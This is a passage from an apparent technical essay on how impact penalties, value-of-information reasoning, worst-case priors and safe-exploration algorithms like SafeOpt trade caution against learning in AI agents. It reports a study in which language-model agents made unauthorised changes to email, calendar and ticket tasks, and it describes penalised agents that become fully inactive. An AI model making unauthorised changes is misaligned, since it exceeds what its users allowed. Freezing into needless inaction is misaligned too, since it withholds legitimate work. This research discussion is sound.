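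One of two closed boxes holds a prize, and the agent considers each box equally likely to hold it. The agent may open only one box, and its only auxiliary goal is to open the one with the prize, which is worth 1. Looking through a window takes one step and reveals where the prize is. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward one step later is worth 99% as much.

If the agent looks now, it can open the right box at the next step, which is worth 0.99. If it does nothing now but can still look at the next step, it opens the right box one step later, which is worth 0.99², or 0.9801. If the window is about to close and the agent does nothing, it has to guess at the next step, which is worth 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495.

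| | The look can wait | Last chance to look |
|---|---|---|
| Value after looking | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Value after doing nothing | 0.9801 | 0.495 |
| Penalty before scaling | about 0.01 | about 0.5 |
| Penalty divided by the value of doing nothing | about 0.01 | 1 |

In the last-chance case, the scaled penalty of 1 is as large as the penalty for destroying both boxes, although the agent has only looked through a window. *Conservative Agency* uses a default weight of 0.67, so looking would reduce the agent's reward by 0.67, compared with the reward of 1 for completing the main task. The agent would look only if the information added more than 0.67 to its main-task reward. AUP can therefore strongly discourage an agent from observing a passing event, though it hardly discourages it from studying a switch that will still be there tomorrow.

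The off-switch produces a similar difference. If the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, disabling it now has an unscaled penalty of only 1. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 100 at a discount of 0.99. Turner and colleagues correct this by comparing what the agent could achieve after several more steps of inaction. Their correction also raises the penalty for gathering some information. If the window stays open for five steps, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of about 0.01 for looking, but a comparison after nine steps gives about 0.5, because by then an agent that hadn't looked would have to guess.

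The penalty also depends on which auxiliary goals the information helps with. If it helps with none, the agent is penalised only for the time spent looking, but each goal it does help with increases another term in the sum. AUP therefore gives the largest penalties for information that is useful for many purposes, which is what an agent with a poor world-model most needs.

Under this definition, however, uncertainty alone adds no penalty. Each Q value is an average over the outcomes the agent considers possible. If an untried action is equally likely to raise that value or lower it by the same amount, the average doesn't change and the penalty is zero, even if both possible changes are large. AUP can therefore permit a gamble that a pessimistic agent would refuse.

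*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines a version of AUP on an agent's beliefs, which compares the expected value of each auxiliary score before and after the agent acts. The paper uses this penalty in a game where the only new information during a round is a person's reply, so it doesn't consider experiments. If the same formula were applied to the boxes, with a score of 1 when the prize is on the left, looking would move the expected score from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. The penalty would be 0.5 even if the agent could put off looking. Nayebi's agent also puts low impact ahead of its task, so the usefulness of looking for the task would not make up for a penalty of that size.

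So far, the evidence that impact penalties hinder exploration is only theoretical. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* had perfect models of their gridworlds, so they had nothing to learn by exploring.

### The agent has to learn its own penalty

An agent can calculate an AUP penalty only if it knows how its actions affect its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. Unless someone gives it a model, it has to learn this by acting. In *Conservative Agency*, the agents that learned the auxiliary values acted at random for the first 4,000 of their 6,000 training episodes.

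*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, whose game worlds are much larger. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. In some tasks the agent earns reward for making grey cells in marked areas, and in another for removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds 4 to the score.

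For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random. The researchers used what it saw to train an encoder, a network that compressed each view of the grid into a single number, and that number became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned, without any penalty, how its actions affected its ability to raise that number. The penalty began at step 1.1 million, and its weight rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 over the remaining 3.9 million steps, while the learned estimates used to compute it stayed fixed.

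The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. In the easiest task of making grey cells, the AUP agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as the unpenalised agent. It matched that agent's reward by step 2.5 million and overtook it by 2.8 million. In a task where new cells appeared at random, it earned 111% of the reward with 39% of the side effects. AUP did less well in the task of clearing red cells, where it reduced side effects by only a quarter. With more green patterns on the grid, it caused 63% as many side effects as the unpenalised agent and earned less reward.

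The researchers also varied the final weight in the easiest task. Their results, averaged over the last 100 episodes of training, show how quickly caution turned into inaction:

| Final weight | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward and caused about half the side effects. At 0.5 it lost more than 60% of its reward, and at 5 it stopped moving. The agents at all three weights first trained for 1.1 million steps without a penalty, so the inactive one had as much early experience as the others. An agent that stayed still from the start would never have collected the data from which it learned its penalty.

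The early freedom is risky. Turner and colleagues note that an AUP agent "can still make expensive mistakes during training". *Towards a New Impact Measure* had predicted that AUP agents would be safer in training because they would avoid an action once they realised its consequences were big, without waiting for someone to call them bad. That is plausible for an agent that can already foresee those consequences. But the SafeLife agent spent more than a fifth of its training learning to foresee them, and the penalty did nothing to protect the green patterns during that time.

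### Exploring first and being careful later

The SafeLife schedule suggests a way to avoid the conflict between caution and learning. The agent can explore freely where mistakes do little harm, such as in a simulator, and become conservative when people start to use it. Once the agent has learned what it needs, it loses little if the penalty stops it from exploring further.

This division also fits the purpose of impact penalties. Lindner et al. define the side effects they want to prevent as those that would remain even if the agent had found the best possible policy for its reward, and they treat accidents during learning as a separate problem. On this view, being a poor training signal for an untrained agent doesn't count against a penalty, since nobody has to apply it that early. Delaying the penalty need not slow learning either. In two of the SafeLife tasks, the AUP agent took about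 as long as the unpenalised agent to reach the latter's final level of reward. Designers can also use the simulator to choose the penalty's weight, and Krakovna recommends simulations close to the setting where they plan to use the agent.

The weak point is the assumption that the agent will already have learned what it needs. Lindner and colleagues note that repeatedly correcting a reward during testing does not guarantee that the agent will avoid side effects in new situations. In SafeLife, AUP reduced side effects by 48% compared with no penalty when the agent trained on the same eight levels throughout. When every episode took place in a new level, AUP reduced them by only 22%, and the agent earned 81% of the unpenalised agent's reward instead of 98%. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single number could not represent so many levels. An encoder that used 16 numbers restored the reward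 but not the larger reduction in side effects.

Those were new levels of the same game, but a home may contain an appliance that no simulator included. A penalty learned in advance could then be too low, so that the agent damages the appliance, or too high, so that it never finds out what the appliance does. In the second case, the original loop returns when the agent meets something new. Krakovna also worries that a penalty that works in tests could give designers a false sense of security and lead them to leave out other safeguards.

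Tests of language-model agents suggest that extensive training isn't enough for an agent to know which changes are acceptable in a particular case. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks to 11 frontier models. The agents made an unauthorised change, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of task. The agents often went wrong when they lacked information about what the particular user wanted, which they could not have learned from any amount of earlier exploration. The study did not test impact penalties.

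Another option is to keep adjusting the weight while the agent is in use. In Overman and Bayati's method, several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a baseline action. After each step, the method changes the weight by

η × (observed harm − α),

where harm lies between 0 and 1, α is the average rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If η is 0.1 and α is 0.05, one step with a harm of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful step.

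This rule prevents one kind of permanent inaction. If the weight is so high that the agent always takes the baseline action, and that action does no harm, the weight keeps falling until another action looks worthwhile. The agent then starts exploring again, but the rule doesn't direct it towards the actions it would learn most from.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which human annotators labelled the unethical choices. In one game, an agent that always took the safest action earned a reward of 35.0. With no penalty, the agent earned 54.0 and its rate of avoidable violations was 21.5%. With a target rate of 15%, it earned 55.5 and the rate fell to 12.7%. A stricter target of 5% lowered the reward to 39.5 and the rate to 6.2%, slightly over the target after 100 steps.

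The method has to observe harm before it can correct the weight. Its guarantee covers the average rate of harm over a long run, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It could work for an agent whose mistakes each lose a little reward. It offers little protection against a trap, because the weight would be raised only after the agent was already caught.

### Asking which changes are allowed

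Designers can also use information about which changes people mind, instead of a general penalty on change. Krakovna doubts that an impact measure can be useful without some such information. She discusses an example in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters depends on whether the water was special to someone, which the agent cannot tell from the size of the change. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. No value of λ corrects this, because the penalty measures the waste's mass rather than its toxicity.

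Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018, 2020) proposed that the agent ask a human overseer which features of the environment it may change. Lindner et al. describe the agent as selecting the questions whose answers would be most informative. In the 2018 paper, the agent chooses them by minimax regret, minimising the greatest possible loss from what it still doesn't know. Suppose the household robot may ask one question and leaves alone anything it has no permission to move. Moving a shoe rack would let it earn 4 more, and moving a rug would let it earn 1 more. If it asks about the rug, it may miss a gain of 4 that the resident would have allowed. It asks about the rack instead, because then it can miss at most 1.

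Permission can remove the penalty that discourages an agent from experimenting. If the resident says that the robot may operate anything in the hallway, the robot can press the switch to find out what it does. But permission removes only the penalty for having effects, and the action may still be unsafe. The resident may have forgotten that the switch controls the freezer, in which case neither of them understands what the robot has permission to do. An agent could also ask a mentor whether an unfamiliar action is safe.

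An impact penalty could also help an agent decide when to ask. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of always subtracting it from the reward. In the two-box example, the agent would ask for permission because the penalty for a last look is high. The resident would probably agree, but the window might close before the agent got an answer.

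Penalising agents for wrong actions may not teach them to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained tool-using agents on examples of actions they should not take. None of the trained versions learned to ask for clarification on new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. The paper connects this with earlier work in which agents learned to handle vague requests by training on dialogues that showed them how to ask. An impact penalty likewise makes an action less attractive without showing the agent what question to ask.

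AUP could even discourage the agent from asking the question. A useful answer increases the agent's abilities just as a look through the window does, so the two-box calculation applies here too. If the resident will still be there at the next step, the penalty for asking now is almost zero. If the resident is about to leave, the penalty can be as high as for the last look, unless the designer exempts questions from it.

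## The view that an agent should weigh the value of information

On this view, an agent should maximise expected reward and count what it will learn from an action as part of the action's value. It then needs no separate rules for exploring and for holding back.

Suppose the household robot gives an 80% chance to the model in which the hallway switch works a lamp, where pressing it would gain 10 units of reward. It gives the other 20% to the model in which the switch cuts the power to the freezer, where pressing it would lose 100. Pressing the switch has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the robot leaves it alone. But it could safely trace the cable first and press the switch only if the cable leads to the lamp. By the same calculation, tracing the cable is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot will do it if the lost cleaning time is worth less than 8.

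A pessimistic robot would not trace the cable. In its worst model the cable leads to the freezer, so tracing it would take time without changing the robot's decision to leave the switch alone. A robot that planned only one step ahead would also count just the lost time, and a robot with an AUP penalty might lose reward because of what it learned. If the view is right, caution and learning conflict only when an objective omits some of the benefit of information or penalizes the agent for getting it.

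### Good's theorem and the price of information

The mathematical basis for the view is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that getting free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Evidence is free if the agent can get it before acting, without giving anything up and without changing the available acts or their payoffs. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

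*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin flip determines which urn a marble will come from, and the agent may bet on black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong. If the agent doesn't know which urn it is, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the agent learns which urn it is before betting, it bets only if the urn is the black one, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

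The proof is short. Number the possible acts j and the possible pieces of news k. Let f(j, k) be the probability of hearing news k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that news. An agent that decides without the news has to pick one act for every case, so it can expect

max over j of Σₖ f(j, k).

An agent that hears the news first can pick a different act in each case, so it can expect

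Σₖ max over j of f(j, k).

Let j₀ be the best act without the news. After any news k, the agent can ignore it and still choose j₀, so the maximum of f(j, k) over j is at least f(j₀, k). Adding up over all k shows that the second amount is at least as large as the first. The agent gains something if there is a chance of news that would make another act better than j₀.

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, had put this difference to practical use in 1966. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding with the news minus the expected utility of deciding without it. If utility is measured in money, this is the most an agent should pay for the news. In the urn example, the news is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the urns instead held eight and two black marbles, it would be worth only 0.1. News that cannot change an agent's decision is worth nothing to that agent, even if it is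 informative. This would be the case if the urns held seven and three black marbles, because the agent would bet on black whichever urn it was.

Good's theorem assumes that information is free, which requires both that it carry no fee and that learning it not change the payoffs of later choices. Bradley and Steele give the example of someone who learns who the murderer is before deciding whether to read a detective novel. Learning this spoils the book and so changes the payoff of reading it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. An impact penalty violates the same condition. If a robot loses reward for looking through a window, the look is not free, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robot will want to look.

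### Planning over future beliefs

Experiments usually cost something, and they change the world as well as the agent's beliefs. An agent can allow for both by planning over its own future beliefs. Let b be its current belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to its world-models. (If the agent cannot see the whole state of the world, b also covers what it cannot see.) Let V(b, n) be the most reward the agent can expect in the n steps that remain. Then

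V(b, n) = max over a of [r(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(b′, n − 1)].

The term r(b, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a. The sum is over the possible next observations o, and b′ is the agent's belief after it sees o and updates by Bayes' rule. The value of information enters through b′, because an action that earns little now can still be the best choice if it is likely to give the agent a belief that lets it choose better later. If the planner used b in place of b′, it would account for an action's effects on the world but not for what the agent learns from it.

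An agent that plans this way needs no bonus for novelty. It explores more when it has more steps left to use the results, as the expected-value agent did in the ten-round example, and it stops exploring when no likely result would change what it does. It also weighs a trap like any other outcome, by how likely it is and how much reward the agent would lose.

Control engineers reached the same idea by studying machines that have to be steered while their behaviour is still uncertain. In the 1960s the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller's action can have a dual effect, since it moves the system and also changes how accurately the controller can estimate it. Dual control takes account of both effects. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) contrast it with ordinary feedback control, which uses all past measurements but plans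 as if there will be no more. A dual controller chooses its present action partly by predicting how informative its future measurements will be, though it cannot know their values.

### Caution and probing as two costs

Bar-Shalom and Tse split the expected cost of an action u into three parts:

expected cost = deterministic cost(u) + caution cost(u) + probing cost(u).

The deterministic part is what the action would cost if the controller's estimates were exact. The caution part is the extra cost from uncertainty that the action cannot reduce, although the action can increase that uncertainty's effect. A large input through a poorly known gain has an unpredictable effect, so this part usually favours small actions. The probing part is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions. Informative actions lower this part, which is the predicted future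 variance multiplied by a weight that is roughly the value of future information.

The reactor valve from the discussion of cautious control can show how the parts combine. Take an estimated gain of 1 with a variance of 4, a noise variance of 1 and a desired change of 1 degree. The cautious controller opens the valve by 0.2 and removes about 14% of its uncertainty about the gain. Now suppose that every unit of variance it leaves behind will add 1 to its later costs. Leaving out the noise, which the action cannot affect, the total to minimise is

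(1 − u)² + 4u² + 4/(4u² + 1).

The first two terms are the deterministic and caution costs, and the third is the probing cost. The total is lowest when u is about 0.56. The controller still acts less strongly than it would if it treated its estimate as exact (u = 1), but it opens the valve nearly three times as far as the cautious controller does and removes about 55% of its uncertainty.

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested their method on seven versions of a two-step problem. They found the best possible first input by simulating each candidate 10,000 times. In one version, the initial estimate of the gain was zero, so the controller couldn't predict whether a positive input would push the system up or down. Every method that didn't probe chose an input of zero, an extreme case of the turn-off phenomenon, and had an average cost of 24.10. The dual controller chose 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.70.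 The best possible first input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

The other six versions, in which caution outweighed probing, give the view less support. In all six, a simpler controller that allowed for its present uncertainty, but not for what it would learn, came closer to the best possible cost than the dual controller did. In one, the dual controller did worse than a controller that ignored uncertainty, at 0.681 against 0.656. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the simpler controller's success partly to the short horizon, which left only one step to use new information. Probing was worth most where a cautious controller would otherwise have done nothing. In these six versions, the simpler controller's inputs were not zero, so it also learned something by accident.

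### Why agents have to approximate

The dual controller fell short of the best possible action because it only approximated the calculation that the view recommends. Very few control problems have known exact solutions. An agent with two actions and two possible observations per step faces about a million possible histories over ten steps and about 10¹⁸ over thirty. Planning over beliefs instead of histories helps only if the beliefs are simple. For a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters, a controller that summarises its belief by averages, variances and correlations needs 54 numbers, and a table that allowed ten values for each would have 10⁵⁴ entries.

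Bar-Shalom and Tse avoid such a table by keeping only these summary numbers, following one likely path into the future for each candidate action, and estimating the loss that small deviations from that path would cause. With this method, a twenty-step problem with three state variables and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a 1970s mainframe. The estimate can be poor when the real future differs greatly from the assumed path, and the results above show that it can lead the agent to probe too much or too little.

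Another shortcut is to calculate the value of one observation at a time. This can miss information that is useful only in combination. Suppose an agent wins 1 if it correctly guesses whether two hidden fair coins match. Without looking, its expected prize is 0.5. Seeing one coin has no value by itself, but seeing both raises the expected prize to 1. An agent that looks only one observation ahead won't give up any reward to see either coin.

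In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, Schneider kept caution but dropped probing. The task was to move a simulated cart to a target 17 units away as fast as possible without dropping the pole balanced on it. Dropping the pole carried a penalty of a million. A planner that treated its learned model as exact failed from that distance. The cautious planner, using the same 50 data points, kept the pole within about 7 degrees of upright and reached the target at a cost of 12,393. After Schneider added the data from that run, the cost fell to 7,114 and then to 6,270 on the third run, and the controller never dropped the pole.

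This controller became less cautious, although it placed no value on information, because it couldn't do well by standing still. It incurred a penalty for every step it spent away from the target, so it had to move, and each run took it slightly beyond the region its earlier data covered. The robot in the hallway incurs no penalty it can detect by leaving the switch alone, so it would get no such data. Dropping the probing part is therefore safest where the task forces the agent to keep learning.

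### A prior that rules out every experiment

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent can judge the value of information only by its own beliefs. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows how badly this can go. Under this prior, departing from a chosen policy probably leads to zero reward for ever. They prove that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ (a weighted average of all computable environments) and any ε above 0, there is another universal mixture under which the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. This holds as long as the agent has followed π so far and ξ gives π a value above ε. While the agent follows π, it sees nothing that could change the prior's odds of 1 to ε that departing from π leads to zero reward for ever.

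*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a later version of the theorem, in which every environment is paired with another that behaves the same until the agent departs from the policy, and then punishes it. The agent can then learn which environment it is in as well as any Bayesian could, without ever weakening its belief in the punishment.

This agent doesn't violate Good's theorem. Suppose ε is 0.1, the agent's policy is worth 0.11, and an alternative would be worth 1 if there were no hell, which the agent gives a probability of 1/11. If someone could tell the agent whether hell was real without it having to leave the policy, it would expect 10/11 × 0.11 + 1/11 × 1, or about 0.19. This information is therefore worth about 0.08, nearly three quarters of the 0.11 it now expects. But the agent can only find out by departing from the policy, and it expects only about 0.09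 from doing so, so by its own beliefs it is right to stay with the policy.

A defender of the view can reply that no method of choosing actions works well with absurd beliefs, so designers should avoid such priors. That reply is enough for an agent that only predicts, because a universal predictor sees the right answer after every prediction, whatever it guessed, and changing its prior adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee exists for AIXI. For any computable policy, however poor, some universal prior makes AIXI earn within ε of what that policy would earn, in every environment.

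A less extreme prior can also do harm. Suppose the robot's 20% chance that the switch controls the freezer should have been 1%. Pressing would then be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If the cable runs inside the wall and nobody is there to ask, the robot will keep its 20% estimate and continue to leave the switch alone. Leike and Hutter mention three remedies: an added exploration component, a drive to seek knowledge, and optimism about untested environments. All three make the agent explore more than its own estimate of the value of information would justify, so anyone who adopts one can no longer claim that this estimate is enough.

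*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory of AIXI to agents that model themselves as part of the world. AIXI has beliefs only about its surroundings, whereas an embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes that include its own behaviour, and it updates them on its actions as well as its observations. The paper proves that such an agent's predictions become accurate if it gives some weight to the true universe from the start. But this guarantee covers only the history that the agent's own behaviour produces, so the agent can keep false beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently.

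Under the paper's definitions, updating on its own actions can also give the agent a new reason to avoid an experiment. Suppose the robot assigns 99% probability to a universe in which it presses the switch once in 10,000 chances and earns 0.5 per step, and 1% to a universe in which it presses the switch 99% of the time and earns nothing. Its actions don't affect reward in either universe. But if the robot considers pressing the switch, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the bad universe from 1% to about 99%, because the robot is much more likely to press it there. The robot expects about 0.005 per step if it presses and about 0.5 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone. It then becomes even more confident that it is in the good universe. An agent that updated only on its observations would be indifferent to pressing, so even a tiny benefit would lead it to press.

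### Free news that a worst-case agent refuses

Good's theorem assumes that the agent assigns a single probability to each event. Many decision theorists think that an agent with little evidence should instead keep a set of priors. A cautious agent can then judge each act by its expected utility under the prior least favourable to that act, and choose the act that scores highest. Such an agent may turn down free evidence and even pay to avoid it.

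Suppose an agent is offered a bet on a fair coin toss that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The bet has an expected value of 1, so the agent accepts. The agent also knows that an unrelated event, such as rain in a distant town, has some probability p from 0.1 to 0.9, but knows nothing more about p. Before deciding whether to bet, the agent can find out for free whether the coin and the event "match". They match if the coin lands heads and it rains, or if it lands tails and the town stays dry.

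The probability of a match is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. The probability of heads given a match is 0.5p/0.5 = p, and given no match it is 1 − p. So before the news every prior in the set puts heads at exactly 0.5, but after either piece of news the priors disagree and range from 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers and statisticians call this spreading dilation. It changes the value of the bet as follows:

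| Prior probability of rain | Bet's value after a match | Bet's value after no match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 1 |

After a match, the worst prior gives the bet a value of −0.6, so the agent refuses it and gets 0. After no match, a different prior is the worst, but it also gives the bet a value of −0.6, so the agent refuses again. If the agent thinks ahead, it knows that it will end up with 0 if it hears the news and 1 if it doesn't, so it would give up any amount below 1 to avoid hearing it. The pessimistic agent in the ten-round example had a loss of 0.4 to avoid, whereas hearing this news does not itself reduce the agent's payoff.

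After the news, the bet's worst value is 4 times the lowest p in the set, minus 1, so the agent refuses only if the set includes values of p below 0.25. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent would still bet.

Bradley and Steele explain a similar example with urns by treating the set of priors as a committee. Each member has a single probability, so Good's theorem applies to each. In the coin example, the member who puts rain at 0.9 would bet after a match and refuse otherwise, and expects 1.3. The member who puts rain at 0.1 would do the opposite and also expects 1.3. Both would welcome the news if they could decide alone afterwards. But they know the committee will follow its most pessimistic member, whoever that turns out to be, so they agree it is better not to know.

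### Whether to change the beliefs, the rule or the commitment

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) argues that aversion to information is absurd enough to count against the whole approach of modelling agents as ambiguity averse. A 2008 draft of the essay, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, compares such an agent to a statistician who would rather not look at all the available data. It can be sensible for people to bind themselves against outside forces, as a smoker does by throwing away cigarettes, but a set of priors is only a way of thinking about uncertainty, and the agent could replace it on noticing that it leads to avoiding information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people learn to be cautious about unknown odds from dealing with opponents who can manipulate them, and then misapply that caution when nobody can. Their argument implies that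 a designer should give the agent a single prior.

Others keep the set and change how the agent updates it. The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let the agent drop priors that would overturn its original plan. In the coin example, an agent that planned to bet on heads would drop every p below 0.25 after hearing of a match. The worst remaining value of the bet is then 0, so the agent has no reason to refuse it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent's beliefs depend on what it wants as well as on what it has learned. If the agent had planned the same bet on tails, the same news would have made it drop every p above 0.75. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, shares some of their discomfort but points out that the purpose of these rules is to keep the agent to its plan.

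The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict which sets of priors an agent may have. If one prior is credible after a match and another is credible after no match, the set must also contain a prior that combines them. This prevents the agent from changing its mind, but in the coin example it would also make the agent doubt a coin that it knows to be fair. The set would have to include a prior in which heads has a probability of 0.1 after either piece of news, and therefore 0.1 before it. The news would do no harm only because the agent would already have refused the bet.

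Bradley and Steele keep the set of priors and ordinary updating but change the decision rule. Their rule excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every prior. Betting and refusing are therefore both permissible after the news. Before the news, the member who puts rain at 0.9 can't tell which the committee will choose, so that member thinks hearing the news could be worth anything from −0.3 to 1.3. Not hearing it is worth 1, which lies inside that range, so neither option excludes the other. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits an agent to accept free evidence. The rule sometimes also permits paying to avoid the evidence, but never requires doing so, and they argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors can do better.

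An agent still has to choose among the options that its rule permits. In the ten-round example, the rule would neither require nor forbid trying the unknown option, because trying it is better in one case and worse in the other. If the designer told the agent to pick the permitted option with the best worst case, it would again refuse the news about the coin. If the designer told it to prefer the more informative permitted option, it would accept the news, but it would also try an option that might be a trap.

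Siniscalchi defends the worst-case agent on different grounds. He argues that such an agent dislikes losing control over its later choices, and that news is harmful only because it causes that loss. In one of his examples, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent may take a bet that pays 10 on black or yellow, or one that pays 10 on red. Without more information, it takes the black-or-yellow bet, which has an expected value of at least 3.33. Suppose it could first learn whether the ball was yellow. The best plan would be to take the black-or-yellow bet if the ball was yellow and the red bet otherwise, because that pays 10 on either red or yellow and has an expected value of 6.67 under every prior. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it has to consider that there may be no red balls, so it abandons the plan.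 It ends up with 3.33 again, losing the 3.33 it would have gained from the information by keeping to the plan.

If the agent can commit to a whole policy in advance, free evidence can never lower its worst-case value. Every plan that was available without the evidence is still available with it, since the agent can commit to ignoring it. In the coin example, the agent would commit to betting whichever evidence it receives, which is worth 1 under every prior. A designer can arrange this more easily for a program than for a person, by having the program choose a policy once and follow it. However, the agent must then sometimes take a bet that, after the evidence arrives, is worth −0.6 under its worst credible model.

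Committing to a policy in advance does not make an agent explore when exploring means giving up reward. The pessimistic agent in the ten-round example already ranks whole policies, and it still does not try the unknown option.

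## The view that an agent should explore only where safety is assured

The pessimistic agent in the ten-round example uses its worst-case score to judge both how dangerous an untried option could be and how much it is worth. Supporters of safe exploration would use that score only to judge danger. They think caution should limit where an agent experiments but shouldn't lower its estimate of what it might find there.

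The LCB rule picks the first of the two arms whose confidence intervals ran from 0.40 to 0.60 and from 0.27 to 1.13. If the designer instead lets the agent try any arm whose lower bound is above a safety threshold of 0.25, the agent may try either arm, and it can pick the second because that arm might be much better. If the threshold were 0.3, the agent could not try the second arm until it had other evidence that the arm was safe.

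The case for this view depends on treating harm and disappointment differently. A loss of 0.4 in one round is worth accepting to find out whether an option is good, but an agent can never make up for falling into a trap. An agent that weighs the value of information compares both kinds of loss with the expected gain in the same way, so if it overestimates the gain, it may fall into the trap. A constraint prevents this by ruling out any action outside the safe set, however large the expected benefit. The constraint can also be loosened over time, since results from inside the safe set can show that nearby actions are safe too.

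### SafeOpt

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It repeatedly chooses from a finite set of decisions, such as the settings of a medical device. Each decision has an unknown score, and trying it gives a noisy measurement of that score. SafeOpt has to find a decision with a high score without trying any that score below a threshold h.

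The designer supplies at least one decision that is already known to be safe, and a number L that limits how much the score can change per unit of distance between two decisions. The designer also supplies a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every decision from the measurements so far and puts a confidence interval around each prediction. In each round, SafeOpt takes five steps:

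1. It updates the confidence interval of every decision.
2. It adds a decision x′ to the safe set if some decision x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here l(x) is the lower end of x's interval and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two. Then x′ is safe even if x is as bad as the data allow and the score falls as fast as it can on the way to x′.
3. It marks the safe decisions that might be the best, which are those whose upper end is at least as high as every lower end in the safe set.
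4. It marks the safe decisions that might enlarge the set. A decision qualifies if a score at the upper end of its interval would let step 2 add something new.
5. It tries the marked decision with the widest interval.

Suppose a therapist is tuning a nerve stimulator whose dial runs from 0 to 16. A score below 2 means pain, and the score changes by at most 1 between neighbouring settings, so h is 2 and L is 1. The therapist knows that setting 3 is safe. The true scores, which nobody knows, rise from 1 at setting 0 to 6 at setting 5, fall to 1 at setting 10, and rise again to 7 at setting 16, always by 1 per setting. For simplicity, suppose repeated trials of a setting narrow its interval to half a point on either side of the true score and no further.

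| Setting tried | Confidence interval | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 2 to 6 |
| 6 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 2 to 8 |
| 8 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2 to 8 |
| 5 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 2 to 8 |

Setting 3 scores at least 3.5, so a setting one notch away scores at least 2.5 and is safe. A setting two notches away might score 1.5, so SafeOpt doesn't try it yet. Trying setting 4 then makes settings 5 and 6 available. Setting 8 scores poorly, but it was worth trying because a better score there would have made the settings beyond it available. SafeOpt ends at setting 5, the best it can reach.

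An algorithm that skipped step 4 would have no reason to test poor settings at the edge of the safe set. Sui and colleagues ran such an algorithm on 100 randomly generated score functions. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, and SafeOpt found better decisions on average. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the opposite failure. An algorithm that only tries to enlarge the safe set keeps sampling near the border until it has measured it very precisely, and only then looks for good decisions inside.

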